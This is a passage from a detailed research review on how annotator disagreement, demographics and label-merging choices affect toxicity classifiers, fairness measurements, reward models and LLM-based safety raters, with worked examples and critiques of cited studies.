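Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues found in 2023 that a model that had learned from each person's own labels predicted toxicity labels no better with real demographic groups than with shuffled ones. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (Cai and Zafarani, 2026) counts a 2025 follow-up, *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues), among the studies in which demographics added little or made predictions worse. Zhang and Çöltekin report clear gains from using demographics, as do Gupta and colleagues.

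Part of the conflict comes from researchers' choice of comparison models. Zhang and Çöltekin's text-only model scored 0.415 on hate speech, compared with 0.725 for their demographic model. But the text-only model had learned from majority labels and had to predict individual ones, and it did worse than answering "yes" every time. When they switched the text encoder to RoBERTa, the text-only model scored 0.702 and the demographic model 0.710. Two simpler ways of adding demographics did slightly worse than using the text alone.

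Results also depend on whether a model has seen the test annotators before, since a detailed profile can identify them. The AUC scores in the table are the chance, in percent, that a model scores a randomly chosen "hateful" or "offensive" label above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would score 50.

| Study and data | Test annotators also in training data | Text only | With demographics |
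|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and Zafarani, Measuring Hate Speech | none | AUC 87.1 | AUC 87.4 |
| Cai and Zafarani, POPQUORN | yes | AUC 71.6 | AUC 75.7 |
| Zhang and Çöltekin, hate speech | nearly all | F1 0.702 | F1 0.710 |
| Zhang and Çöltekin, toxicity | about two-thirds | F1 0.613 | F1 0.645 |

The gain was smallest where every test annotator was new. Cai and Zafarani explain the larger gain on POPQUORN differently. That dataset has few comments, and its makers deliberately chose many disputed ones, so the text alone is less informative. Both explanations could be true, and a test on POPQUORN with new annotators would help separate the two effects.

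Cai and Zafarani also randomly split the Measuring Hate Speech corpus into training and test data 1,400 times, always testing on new annotators and new comments. Demographics helped more when annotators disagreed little in the training data. With three label categories, they also helped more when annotators disagreed a lot in the test data. In one favourable split, real demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while shuffled ones lowered it slightly. In an unfavourable split, AUC stayed at 92.3. The favourable conditions are somewhat artificial, because a deployed system will usually judge comments about as contentious as the ones it learned from.

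Their own model, which produced the first two rows of the table, relies on demographics mainly when the text leaves it unsure:

final scores = text scores + α × demographic correction

The weight α runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the uncertainty of the text-only prediction. The correction helped most on disputed comments and sometimes made predictions worse on unanimous ones. Another test paired people who had given opposite labels to the same comment and checked whether the model predicted a higher probability of a "hateful" label for the person who had given it. The model did better on this test with real demographics than with shuffled ones, so it had learned something about who disagrees.

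It is harder to say which attributes matter. Zhang and Çöltekin conclude that education is most strongly associated with annotators' perspectives, because people with similar learned profiles had the same level of education 2.6 to 2.9 times as often as chance would predict, compared with about 1.6 times for gender. But two random people have about a 50% chance of being the same gender, so that ratio can't go much above 2. If we correct for chance as Cohen's kappa does, gender scores higher, at 0.65 in both datasets, compared with 0.51 and 0.60 for education. The model also builds its profiles from demographics, so people with similar profiles would tend to have similar demographics anyway.

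In October 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether demographics help predict average judgments more than individual ones. They trained four language models to predict offensiveness labels, with and without a description of the annotator. For individual labels, F1 was 0.357 without demographics and 0.351 with them. But when they averaged the predictions for each text, adding demographics reduced the mean squared error against the real share of "offensive" labels from 0.120 to 0.075. The best results came from models that first reasoned about how the text might affect someone with that background.

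Individual differences partly cancel out in an average, but a predicted average can also improve just because the model's answers vary across annotators. Suppose 30% of people find a text offensive. A model given no information about the annotators may answer "no" for all of them, so its predicted share is 0 and its squared error is 0.09. A model that answers "yes" for a random 20% of profiles has a squared error of 0.01, even if those are the wrong people.

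The models without demographics overestimated agreement. They predicted that 37% of the texts would each offend fewer than 10% of people, but only 17% did. Adding demographics and reasoning lowered the predicted share to 26%, so some of the improvement came from predicting more disagreement in general. The models also learned something about particular groups, such as which ones tend to find more texts offensive. But when a group's reaction to a text differed from its usual tendency, even the best method predicted the direction of the difference less than 4 percentage points more often than chance.

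These findings are compatible with Gupta and colleagues' larger gains. Their test used only labels from people judging posts about their own group, where identity is most likely to matter, and their target-only model wasn't given the annotator's group. Shuffling the annotators' groups, as Cai and Zafarani did on the same corpus, would show how much of the 0.16 lead in macro-F1 depends on who the annotators are.

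## How does the choice of labels change the bias measured in a trained classifier?

Gupta and colleagues scored their models only against labels from the targeted group. The same models would have scored differently against majority-vote labels, and the gap between groups might also have been different.

Labels affect measured bias both in training, where they influence which comments the classifier flags, and in testing, where they determine which of its decisions count as errors. Most studies use the same annotators, and the same rule for merging their labels, for both training and testing. Replacing both sets of labels can change the measured bias a lot even if the classifier flags almost the same comments.

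### One classifier, two sets of test labels

Suppose general raters call 20 of 100 comments about a group toxic. Raters who belong to the group call the same 20 toxic, plus 10 others. A classifier flags 18 of the 20, 5 of the disputed 10, and 1 of the remaining 70.

| | General raters' labels | In-group raters' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments missed | 2 of 20 (10%) | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Harmless comments flagged | 6 of 80 (7.5%) | 1 of 70 (1.4%) |

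Suppose that, on comments about everyone else, the classifier misses 15% of toxic comments and flags 4% of harmless ones under either set of labels. The classifier then over-flags comments about the group when judged by the general raters' labels, but under-protects the group when judged by the in-group labels. A developer who saw only the first result might raise the threshold for flagging comments about the group, and the classifier would then miss even more of what the group considers abuse.

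Changing the labels reverses the equal opportunity gap, from 5 percentage points in the group's favour to 8 points against it. The demographic parity gap stays the same because the classifier flags 24 of the 100 comments whichever labels the researcher uses.

### What early studies took as the truth

Maarten Sap led the best-known study of dialect bias in toxicity classifiers, published in 2019. According to *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, the study found that Perspective API was more likely to give high toxicity scores to comments in African American English than to other comments. The same paper cites Davidson and colleagues, whose classifier flagged "Black-aligned" tweets as sexist at nearly twice the rate of "White-aligned" ones, even though experts had labelled its training data.

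These comparisons of scores and flagging rates don't require a correct answer for each tweet, but they can't show that the flagged tweets were harmless. To count false alarms, Sap's team had to rely on the labels already in the datasets. But annotators rated AAE tweets as less offensive when the team told them the likely dialect or race of a tweet's author.

If the original annotators had misunderstood the dialect, a classifier that copied their mistakes would be scored as correct, and the study would have undercounted the false alarms. The size of the bias therefore depends on which of the two sets of labels is right.

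Lucas Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw largely avoided this problem in 2018. They found that a toxicity classifier gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because words like "gay" appeared disproportionately often in toxic training comments. They measured the bias with template sentences in which only the identity word changed. Hardly anyone, gay or straight, would call that example toxic, so a high score for it is a false alarm under any plausible set of labels. But such sentences can't show how a classifier scores remarks that people disagree about.

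Dixon's team reduced the bias by adding harmless comments that contained the identity words. Some bias therefore comes from which comments are in the training data, so a developer can't remove it just by having different people label the same comments.

### Training on different pools of raters

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* describes an experiment that varied the training labels but kept the comments the same. The researchers, from Google and Jigsaw, recruited three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African Americans, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly. The researchers left ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening to avoid teaching raters a "correct" answer.

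Each pool rated the same 25,500 news comments, with five ratings per comment. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people and a third mentioned neither.

On average, the pools differed little. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.957 times those of the LGBTQ pool, so if LGBTQ raters called 20% of comments toxic, control raters would call 19.3% toxic. The control and African American pools did not differ significantly on toxicity, although African American raters reported more threats and identity attacks and fewer insults.

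Small average differences between rater pools can hide larger ones on individual comments. On a four-point scale, the control pool's average rating differed from each of the other pools' by at least one point on about 12% of comments, sometimes higher and sometimes lower. One comment joked that a suspect was "not brown enough" to be called a terrorist. All five control raters called it toxic and none of the African American raters did, perhaps because they read it as a criticism of racism. Another comment complained that a news story hadn't mentioned that a killer was black and the victims white. All five African American raters called it toxic and no control rater did.

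However, some of the 12% must be due to chance. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, two panels of five from the same pool will differ by a point or more over 10% of the time. Of the comments with large differences, 71% mentioned an identity, which is only slightly above the overall rate, since two-thirds of all the comments mentioned one of the two groups by design. The researchers compare the 71% with the rate among comments on which two pools' averages matched exactly, which was about 49%.

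The researchers then trained a separate BERT model on each pool's ratings. The table gives each model's AUC scores, which measure the chance that it ranks a toxic text above a harmless one. HateCheck is a set of test cases for hate speech detectors, and Civil Comments is the larger collection that the 25,500 comments came from.

| Test set | Control model | LGBTQ model | African American model |
|---|---|---|---|
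| Synthetic sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The researchers also used the synthetic sentences to test whether the models mistook harmless sentences for toxic ones when they contained identity words. For each word, they measured how well a model ranked toxic sentences without the word above harmless sentences with it. The LGBTQ model did better than the control model for "queer", "homosexual" and "muslim", and slightly better for "gay". The African American model did better than the control model for "muslim" but worse for "gay" and "queer".

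The choice of raters changed the models' behaviour, but not always for the better. The control model gave a comment supporting gay marriage a toxicity score of 0.520, and the LGBTQ model gave it 0.115. But a comment that seems to defend gay people against a religious accusation scored 0.385 with the control model and 0.733 with the LGBTQ model. These are among the comments on which the two models differed most, so they don't show how often either kind of change occurred.

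The main weakness, which the researchers acknowledge, is that none of the three test sets used labels from the specialised pools. The LGBTQ model's low score on Civil Comments could mean that it is a worse model, or that it learned LGBTQ raters' views and lost points where the original crowdworkers disagreed with them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to test each of the three models against labels from each of the three pools. The researchers published all 382,500 annotations, so anyone could run this test.

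### Scoring a classifier against individuals

Another option is to compare a classifier's decisions with each annotator's opinion separately. Gordon and colleagues did this with their disagreement deconvolution, which uses people's primary labels to leave out occasional slips:

1. Estimate the rate of slips from repeated labels.
2. Correct each comment's votes for these slips. If 60% of annotators call a comment toxic and 17.6% of answers are slips, the corrected share is (0.6 − 0.176) / (1 − 2 × 0.176), or about 65%.
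3. Draw ten labels at random from the corrected distribution.
4. Compare the classifier's single prediction with each of the ten labels.

They applied this to a classifier with a popular design from Jigsaw's public toxicity competition. They changed only the test labels, so the classifier's predictions stayed the same.

| | Majority labels | Individuals' primary labels |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.973 | 0.726 |
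| Precision (share of flagged comments that are toxic) | 0.527 | 0.514 |
| Recall (share of toxic comments that are flagged) | 0.827 | 0.499 |

Recall fell so far because about half of people's "toxic" judgements are about comments that the majority calls harmless. Even a classifier that always matched the majority would have a recall of only 0.494 and an AUC of 0.734.

Of these scores, only the accuracy is the highest that any classifier could achieve, although Gordon and colleagues describe them all that way. A classifier can increase its recall by flagging more comments. It can also beat an AUC of 0.734 by ranking comments by how many people find them toxic, which a classifier that copies the majority can't do because it gives only "yes" or "no".

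The figures also depend on how the researchers estimated slips. The majority-matching classifier's AUC was 0.806 when they used patterns across annotators instead of repeated labels, and 0.697 with no correction.

The study doesn't break down these results by target group, but the same method could reveal a gap that majority labels hide. Suppose there are 100 comments about each of two groups, and a classifier flags exactly the comments that most people find toxic:

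| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 40 flagged comments | 90% of people say "toxic" | 60% say "toxic" |
| 60 unflagged comments | 10% say "toxic" | 40% say "toxic" |
| Recall, majority labels | 100% | 100% |
| Recall, individuals' labels | 86% | 50% |

The classifier makes no errors and has no equal opportunity gap when scored against majority labels, but the gap is 36 percentage points when it is scored against individual annotators' labels. The gap appears because annotators disagree more about abuse of group B.

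### How fair could any classifier be?

Removing the 36-point gap requires overruling more people. In *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026) estimate the smallest possible increase in how many are overruled. Their method needs only each item's soft label and group, not the text or a trained classifier.

They begin with the lowest error that any classifier could have. If a share *c* of people call a comment toxic, flagging it contradicts 1 − *c* of them and leaving it contradicts *c*. The best decision therefore has an error equal to the smaller of the two:

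lowest possible error = average of min(*c*, 1 − *c*)

The minimum is 10% for group A and 40% for group B, or 25% overall. A classifier reaches it by flagging every comment with a soft label of at least 0.5.

To reduce the gap at the lowest cost, the classifier needs a different threshold for each group. For the equal opportunity gap, the thresholds are:

threshold for A = 1 / (2 − λ/π_A)

threshold for B = 1 / (2 + λ/π_B)

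Here π_A is the share of all items that are both toxic and about group A, and π_B is the corresponding share for group B. The number λ sets the strength of the correction. When λ is 0, both thresholds are 0.5.

In the example, π_A is 0.21 and π_B is 0.24. Setting λ to 0.12 raises A's threshold to 0.70, which changes none of the decisions about A, and lowers B's to 0.40, the score of B's 60 unflagged comments. The classifier can then flag about 43 of them at random. This raises recall for group B to 86% and the overall error from 25% to about 29%. If the soft labels are accurate, no classifier could close the gap with a lower error.

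With real data, Sharma and colleagues use one part of the soft labels to calculate the thresholds and the rest to measure the error and the gap. They repeat this for different values of λ to trace the whole trade-off between the two. A developer can then see how close a classifier is to the limit.

The researchers tested the method on synthetic data, photographs and the Adult dataset, but not on toxicity data. Their estimated limit was lower than the errors of all the competing methods, as it should be, except for one that estimates a different limit.

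The formula would be harder to apply to toxicity datasets, because they have few annotators per text. If 60% of people find a comment toxic, the lowest possible error is 40%. But with three random annotators, the votes will often be unanimous by chance, and the formula will give an average of only 24%. With six annotators, it gives 33%. Small panels therefore make the lowest possible error look lower than it is. If comments about one group also have fewer annotators, part of the estimated difference between groups will come from the smaller panels. The proofs also assume that soft labels can vary continuously, but three annotators can produce only four values.

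The estimated limit also holds only for the annotators who supplied the labels. A different pool would produce different soft labels, and so a different trade-off.

### Do soft labels reduce bias in practice?

There is very little direct evidence on whether training with soft labels instead of majority votes makes errors more equal between the groups that comments are about. *Assessing Fairness in Machine Learning* (van Raalte, 2024), a master's thesis, seems to be the closest comparison, but it compares groups of annotators.

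Van Raalte trained neural networks on hard and soft labels from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, then compared their predictions with labels from different groups of annotators. The main measure was the share of comments a model labeled hateful, divided by the share a group's annotators labeled hateful.

| Group of annotators | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Asian, Black and Latin | 0.70–0.75 | 0.91–0.94 |
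| White | 0.88 | 1.07 |
| Older women | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Older men | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Younger women | 0.89 | 1.10 |
| Younger men | 0.99 | 1.25 |

Average recall also rose, from 0.51 to 0.59, while accuracy stayed at roughly 80%. Van Raalte concludes that soft labels reduced bias against under-represented annotators.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the ratio rose for every group. The models trained on soft labels called more comments hateful, which would also tend to raise recall. The gap between White annotators and the other racial groups hardly changed, from 0.13–0.18 to 0.13–0.16, and the range across the four age and gender groups widened from 0.22 to 0.30. Lowering the threshold of the models trained on hard labels might have had the same effect, so a fair comparison would first adjust both kinds of model to flag the same share of comments. A ratio of 1 also doesn't mean that a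 model and a group of annotators called the same comments hateful.

In an earlier master's thesis, *On the fairness of crowdsourced training data and Machine Learning models*, Balayn (2018) assumes that a model is fair to annotators if it can reproduce each one's own label. By that standard, majority voting favours people with popular opinions. Balayn made toxicity models fairer to people with minority opinions by keeping annotators' labels separate, adding information about each annotator and rebalancing the training data. But a model can also meet this standard by correctly predicting that a bigot will call a slur harmless, which doesn't help the people the slur targets.

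Two studies from 2026 compare hard and soft labels more carefully, but neither reports error rates by target group. Bazaid and Zubiaga report separate results for Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan comments. The table shows the average macro-F1 of their two fine-tuned models.

| Training labels | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.754 | 0.738 | 0.760 | 0.022 |
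| Soft | 0.756 | 0.730 | 0.767 | 0.037 |
| Separate head for each annotator | 0.758 | 0.743 | 0.763 | 0.020 |

These gaps are too similar to show that any method is better, since scores varied between training runs with a standard deviation of up to 0.018. A different group of three annotators labelled each dialect, so a gap could also come from differences between the annotators. Among the three Moroccan annotators, the share of comments labelled sexist ranged from 33% to 55%.

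Their error analysis is more informative about bias. GPT-5.6 Terra, a general-purpose language model, and AraBERT, one of the fine-tuned models, had similar macro-F1 scores on the combined test set (0.799 and 0.771). But even with the annotators' definition of sexism in its prompt, the language model tended to flag religious advice about modesty and neutral debate about gender roles as sexist, while the fine-tuned models tended to miss implied or seemingly flattering sexism.

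Muhumuza and colleagues also found that training labels can change the kind of errors a model makes without changing how many it makes. Besides the hard-label and soft-label models, they trained one with a separate head for each of 106 annotators and averaged the heads' predictions. All three models had an overall accuracy of about 69%. But on disputed posts that the majority called offensive but not hateful, accuracy was 45% with hard labels, 46% with soft labels and 25% with separate heads. The dataset covers several targeted communities, so it would be useful to compare the models' errors by target as well.

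### What a fairness report should state

Xu and Jurgens observe that most fairness evaluations in this field report gaps without defining a fair outcome. Readers can't judge what would be fair without knowing whose labels were treated as correct. A report should therefore state, for both the training and test labels, who the raters were, how many judged each text and what question they answered.

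A report of measured bias should also give the rule for merging labels and say what happened to ties and disputed texts. Gordon and colleagues object to removing texts that people disagree about, because a deployed classifier will still have to judge them. Removal can also hide bias, since some groups may have more disputed comments than others. Agreement filters in stereotype benchmarks similarly remove more of some stereotypes than others. If someone has adjusted the labels to shrink a gap, as FairCrowd does, the report should say so and include results on the original labels.

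Next, the report should give false alarms and missed abuse for each group under every plausible set of labels. These should include at least the labels from general raters and from the people the texts are about, plus those from trained reviewers if the classifier enforces a written policy. In the example of the 100 comments, the report would include both results, that the classifier over-flags by one set of labels and under-protects by the other. Averaging them would hide the disagreement. If the researchers can also train a version of the classifier on each set, they can show how much of the difference comes from the classifier's behaviour and how much from the labels it is tested against.

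Finally, each figure needs a margin of error. The 23% of toxic comments missed in the example is 7 out of 30, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 12% to 41%. This interval accounts only for which comments were sampled. Different annotators might have labelled them differently, and another training run might have produced a slightly different classifier.

Small choices in the calculation can also change the result. When Bazaid and Zubiaga averaged scores over several runs, GPT-5.6 Terra's lead over AraBERT was 0.028, with an interval of 0.003 to 0.053. When they first combined the runs into one decision per comment, the lead was 0.023 and the interval included zero. Both intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of comments. To include other sources, researchers can repeatedly resample both the comments and the annotators, merge the labels again each time, and do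 this for several training runs.

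## What happens when language models are trained on disagreeing raters or replace them?

Ratings of harmful text also shape what chatbots write. As with toxicity classifiers, the outcome depends on whose ratings developers use and how they combine them. Some developers now get these ratings from another language model instead of people.

### From a rating to a chatbot's reply

Developers use people's ratings to train filters that block unsafe prompts, to build tests that score finished chatbots, and to train reward models. A reward model scores possible replies, and the chatbot then learns to write replies that score high.

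To train a reward model, developers show raters two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better. The standard Bradley–Terry model turns the rewards for replies A and B into a predicted preference:

P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

If the rewards are equal, the predicted probability is 50%. If A's reward is 2 points higher, it is 88%.

Rater disagreement can be lost at several points. The original release of HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated replies, left out items with high disagreement. Developers usually keep only the majority's choice for each pair of replies, and many filters reduce harm to "safe" or "unsafe". Even a reward model that learns from every vote gives each reply only one number. As *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) explains, disagreement shrinks the gap between two replies' rewards instead of showing up as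 uncertainty. Equal rewards can therefore mean that everyone finds the two replies equally good, or that half of the raters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

### When raters prefer different replies

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the individual votes in two datasets to measure how often this happens. They counted a pair as divided if raters preferred different replies and at least one of them felt strongly. Raters were divided on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, which has three to five.

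Most of these disagreements weren't about harm. In hand-checked samples of reply pairs that divided raters, the length of the replies contributed to the disagreement in 38% of pairs in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. But in 20% of the MultiPref pairs, the two replies refused or corrected the user in different ways. For example, one user asked why Latinos are privileged. One reply said that Latinos, like everyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and said that they are not privileged. Raters who agree that a question rests on a stereotype can still disagree about how a chatbot should answer it.

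Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on each dataset. One, trained on merged scores, predicted a score from 1 to 5 for each reply in HelpSteer2. The average gap between its scores for two replies was 1.57 when raters agreed on a winner, 0.86 when most raters called the pair a tie, and 1.34 when raters strongly preferred different replies. The researchers conclude that reward models score pairs that divide raters much like pairs they agree on, though for this model the gap was a little smaller when raters were divided.

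They also tested whether a small gap could identify the strongly divided pairs. Ordinary reward models had AUC scores from 0.40 to 0.49, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Models that predicted a mean and a variance for each reply scored 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. One that predicted the whole distribution of scores reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2, still only modestly better than guessing. These models predicted raters' preferences about as well as ordinary reward models did.

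Muhumuza and colleagues found that merging raters' votes made their hate speech classifiers overconfident. They suggest that it does the same to reward models, but they call this an untested hypothesis. The reward-model results are consistent with it, although they come mostly from disagreements about style.

Tests of finished chatbots can also overlook disagreement among people. Many of these tests use a language model as a judge to compare two replies. Zhang and colleagues tested one such judge on the MultiPref dataset. It picked a winner in 73.8% of the pairs where people disagreed about which reply was better, and in 73.1% of the pairs where they agreed. When people were divided over whether a chatbot should have refused a request, the judge chose the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. A chatbot designed to refuse whenever a substantial group of raters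 objects would therefore score lower with this judge.

The researchers propose removing divisive prompts from general tests. That would stop the judge from penalising a reasonable policy, but users will still send those prompts, so Gordon and colleagues' objection to removing disputed comments also applies.

More recent methods are designed to keep the disagreement during training. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train a set of reward models together. If 70% of raters prefer reply A to reply B, about 70% of the reward models should score A higher. This requires only the vote shares, not the raters' identities.

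*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) does need to know who gave each vote. It learns a few shared reward functions and gives every rater a personal mix of them:

reward for rater *n* = *w*ₙ₁ × *V*₁ + *w*ₙ₂ × *V*₂ + …

Here each *V* is a shared reward function, and a rater's weights *w* add up to 1. A rater who cares mostly about caution and a little about detail might have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Later stages use these personal models as potential jurors.

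*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* addresses a problem with learning both a mean and a variance from comparisons. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine how much people disagree. The paper proves that extra information from two "anchors" resolves the ambiguity. Its method outperformed others on four datasets, including MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

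None of these methods guarantees that a chatbot will reflect more than one view. As *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out, a developer can model many preferences and still train the chatbot towards a single selected answer.

### Many raters for each conversation

Three to five votes give only a rough idea of how divided people are about a reply. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023, *DICES Dataset*) built DICES, the founding dataset for studying such disagreement in chatbot safety, from conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. In one part, 173 raters from India and the United States judged 990 conversations, with 60 to 70 raters per conversation. In the other, which Oesterling and colleagues used to infer annotators' rules, 123 Americans each judged the same 350 conversations.

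The second part had 104 raters left after the researchers removed those who failed quality checks. If a third of them call a reply unsafe, the standard error of that share is about 0.05, compared with 0.19 for a panel of six. Researchers can also draw small panels from the 104 to see how often the majority label would have been different in a typical dataset.

Raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and a single "yes" made the whole rating "unsafe". Two raters can therefore both rate a reply unsafe for unrelated reasons, one because it repeats a stereotype and the other because it promotes a brand. Overall, 33% of ratings were unsafe, just over 60% were safe, and the rest were unsure.

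Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations, the experts said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe". The reverse happened in only 4%, so the experts were much stricter. They also write the company's guidelines for raters, so they may have recognised violations that the crowd missed or applied a policy that most of the crowd doesn't share. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet reliably separate sincere differences from errors.

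### Predicting one person's view of harm

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) focused on borderline cases in *PLURIHARMS*. They had a language model rewrite 5,692 prompts at 11 levels of harm each, then selected 150 of the results, mostly from the middle of the range. One hundred Americans rated the harm of all 150 from 0 (like asking about the weather) to 100 (like asking how to traffic children). One prompt that divided them was a question that either a researcher or someone in danger might ask, about which objects the academic literature most often mentions in cases of self-harm.

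The researchers then tested whether language models could predict individual ratings. They gave a model the ratings for 100 of the prompts, and it predicted those for the other 50.

| Method | Average error on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, shown the person's own ratings | 19.6 |
| GPT-4.1, shown everyone's average ratings | 25.4 |
| GPT-4.1, shown no ratings | 26.3 |
| WildGuard, probability of harm | 36.4 |
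| Random guesses | 38.6 |
| WildGuard, yes or no | 40.3 |

Average ratings barely reduced the prediction error, while a person's own ratings reduced it by about a quarter. Part of that gain may come from learning how someone uses the scale. If a person never rates anything above 60, a model can make better predictions by learning that limit, without learning anything about their values. These results used 100 ratings from each person, more than most chatbot users would provide, although the method reportedly also did well with fewer, well-chosen ratings.

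WildGuard's yes-or-no answers did worse than random guesses, but the comparison is harsh on a filter that can answer only 0 or 100. If someone rates a prompt 50, either answer is wrong by 50 points. The result still shows how much a yes-or-no label leaves out when people see degrees of harm.

Ratings depended far more on a prompt's content than on who rated it. Features such as a risk to children explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained 2%, or 7% when the analysis included combinations of traits. More liberal raters saw slightly less harm on average, the reverse of what Sap and colleagues had found for anti-Black posts.

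### Raters from different cultures

All of the raters in *PLURIHARMS* lived in the United States. To find out what such a sample might miss, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched for safety datasets that recorded raters' demographics and countries. They found 1,062 candidates from major conferences, but only eight suitable datasets.

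They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey. Its results place countries on two scales, from traditional to secular values and from an emphasis on survival to an emphasis on self-expression. They then modelled each rating as a sum:

rating = average + rater's strictness + item's severity + demographic effects + cultural zone

In six of the eight datasets, adding the cultural zone significantly improved a model that already accounted for demographics, but the improvement was small. On average, cultural zones explained 4.6% of the differences in strictness between raters that demographics had left unexplained. The average falls to 2.7% without one dataset in which raters from different cultures saw different items, so a difference between items could look like a difference between cultures.

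Small average effects can still matter for particular texts. One comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked how long it would take to wise up. None of eight raters from secular, self-expressive countries considered it offensive, but all five from traditional, self-expressive countries did. Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four such quadrants and looked for items that only raters from one quadrant would consider unsafe. These made up 11% to 14% of items in the four largest datasets they could analyse. A project that recruited nobody from that quadrant would label those items safe.

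Those percentages probably include some false alarms. The researchers counted an item if their model gave it more than a 50% chance of being unsafe to just one quadrant. When they required 70%, the share fell to about 3%. An item needed only three raters per quadrant to qualify. If half the people in each of two quadrants find an item unsafe, and three from each rate it, the rule will flag a cultural difference 22% of the time, even though none exists. Shuffling raters between quadrants would show how many flagged items are due to chance.

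### A hundred answers from one model

Recruiting raters from every demographic group is expensive, so some researchers ask a language model to rate in their place. Naseem, Kashyap and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?*, used models instead of people at every step. One model sorted prompts from DICES into categories of harm, another wrote extra prompts, and three more rated the prompts after reading a demographic description. The best rater had a reliability score of 0.87 out of 1, and its ratings changed little with the demographics described. The paper concludes that this kind of evaluation can be "scalable and demographically robust".

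That doesn't follow, because nobody compared the model's ratings with human ratings. A model that ignored the demographic descriptions would also give reliable ratings that changed little with demographics. If real groups disagree about a prompt, low sensitivity to demographics is a fault.

Asking the same model many times doesn't measure how many people find a post toxic. Suppose 30% of people do, and a model answers "toxic" 2% of the time. Asking a hundred randomly chosen people will give an estimate near 30%, while asking the model a hundred times will give one near 2%. Asking the model a million times will measure its own 2% rate more precisely, without bringing the estimate any closer to the public's 30%.

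A developer can get more varied answers from a model by raising its temperature setting, which makes less likely answers more common. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would raise a 2% share of "toxic" answers to 12.5%. This adds no new person's opinion to the data, and the developer could get almost any share below 50% by choosing a different temperature. Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may make the same ones.

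### Which people do models resemble?

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small language models with human annotators on four datasets of abusive language. The models were from the Llama and Qwen families and had 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers called a model's label a "ghost prediction" if no human annotator had chosen it for that text.

All the models were less certain about texts that annotators disagreed on. The larger models usually made fewer ghost predictions but were more confident in the ones they made, so a developer who sends only uncertain labels for human review would miss some ghost predictions. Their number also depends on how many annotators label each text. In the dataset with about 32 annotators per text, people had used 92% of the possible labels on the average text, so there were few labels left that no annotator had chosen.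 In the Measuring Hate Speech data, with about six annotators per text, people had used only 35%.

To see which people the models resembled, Lai and colleagues built a profile of each model from its ghost predictions and compared it with the profiles of annotators in D3CODE, the international dataset of offensiveness ratings. They then calculated what share of each demographic group was among the quarter of annotators closest to the model. If the model matched all groups equally well, each group's share would be 25%.

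The worst-matched group overall was men aged 18 to 30 from sub-Saharan Africa, and the best-matched was women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania.

| Model | African men, profile from D3CODE | African men, profile from other datasets | Oceanian women, profile from D3CODE | Oceanian women, profile from other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 21–22% | 33% | 28–29% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 24% | 22% | 29% | 29% |
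| Qwen 2.5 7B | 18% | 21–22% | 29% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27% | 21–22% | 35% | 28–29% |

Lai and colleagues emphasise that the models look similar when their profiles come from the other three datasets, and suggest that all four learned the same bias from their training text. But these gaps are small. There were 169 men in the African group, so chance alone could put between 18% and 32% of them in the closest quarter. The same annotators also appear in every comparison, so the twelve similar results are not independent.

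When the profiles came from D3CODE itself, Llama 3.2 1B was much further from the African men than chance would predict, while Llama 3.1 8B was slightly closer to them than to the average annotator. The Oceanian women were above 25% every time, so there may be a real difference between the groups, but its size is uncertain.

Other studies point to different gaps. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) cites two from 2025. One found that models agree most with White annotators about offensiveness and politeness, and the other found that they lean towards the views of White and younger people. In the cross-cultural study, Saakyan and colleagues asked four models to predict each quadrant's judgment. For two quadrants, one secular with an emphasis on survival and the other traditional with an emphasis on self-expression, no model clearly beat a baseline that always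 answers "unsafe" on D3CODE.

### Telling a model whom to imitate

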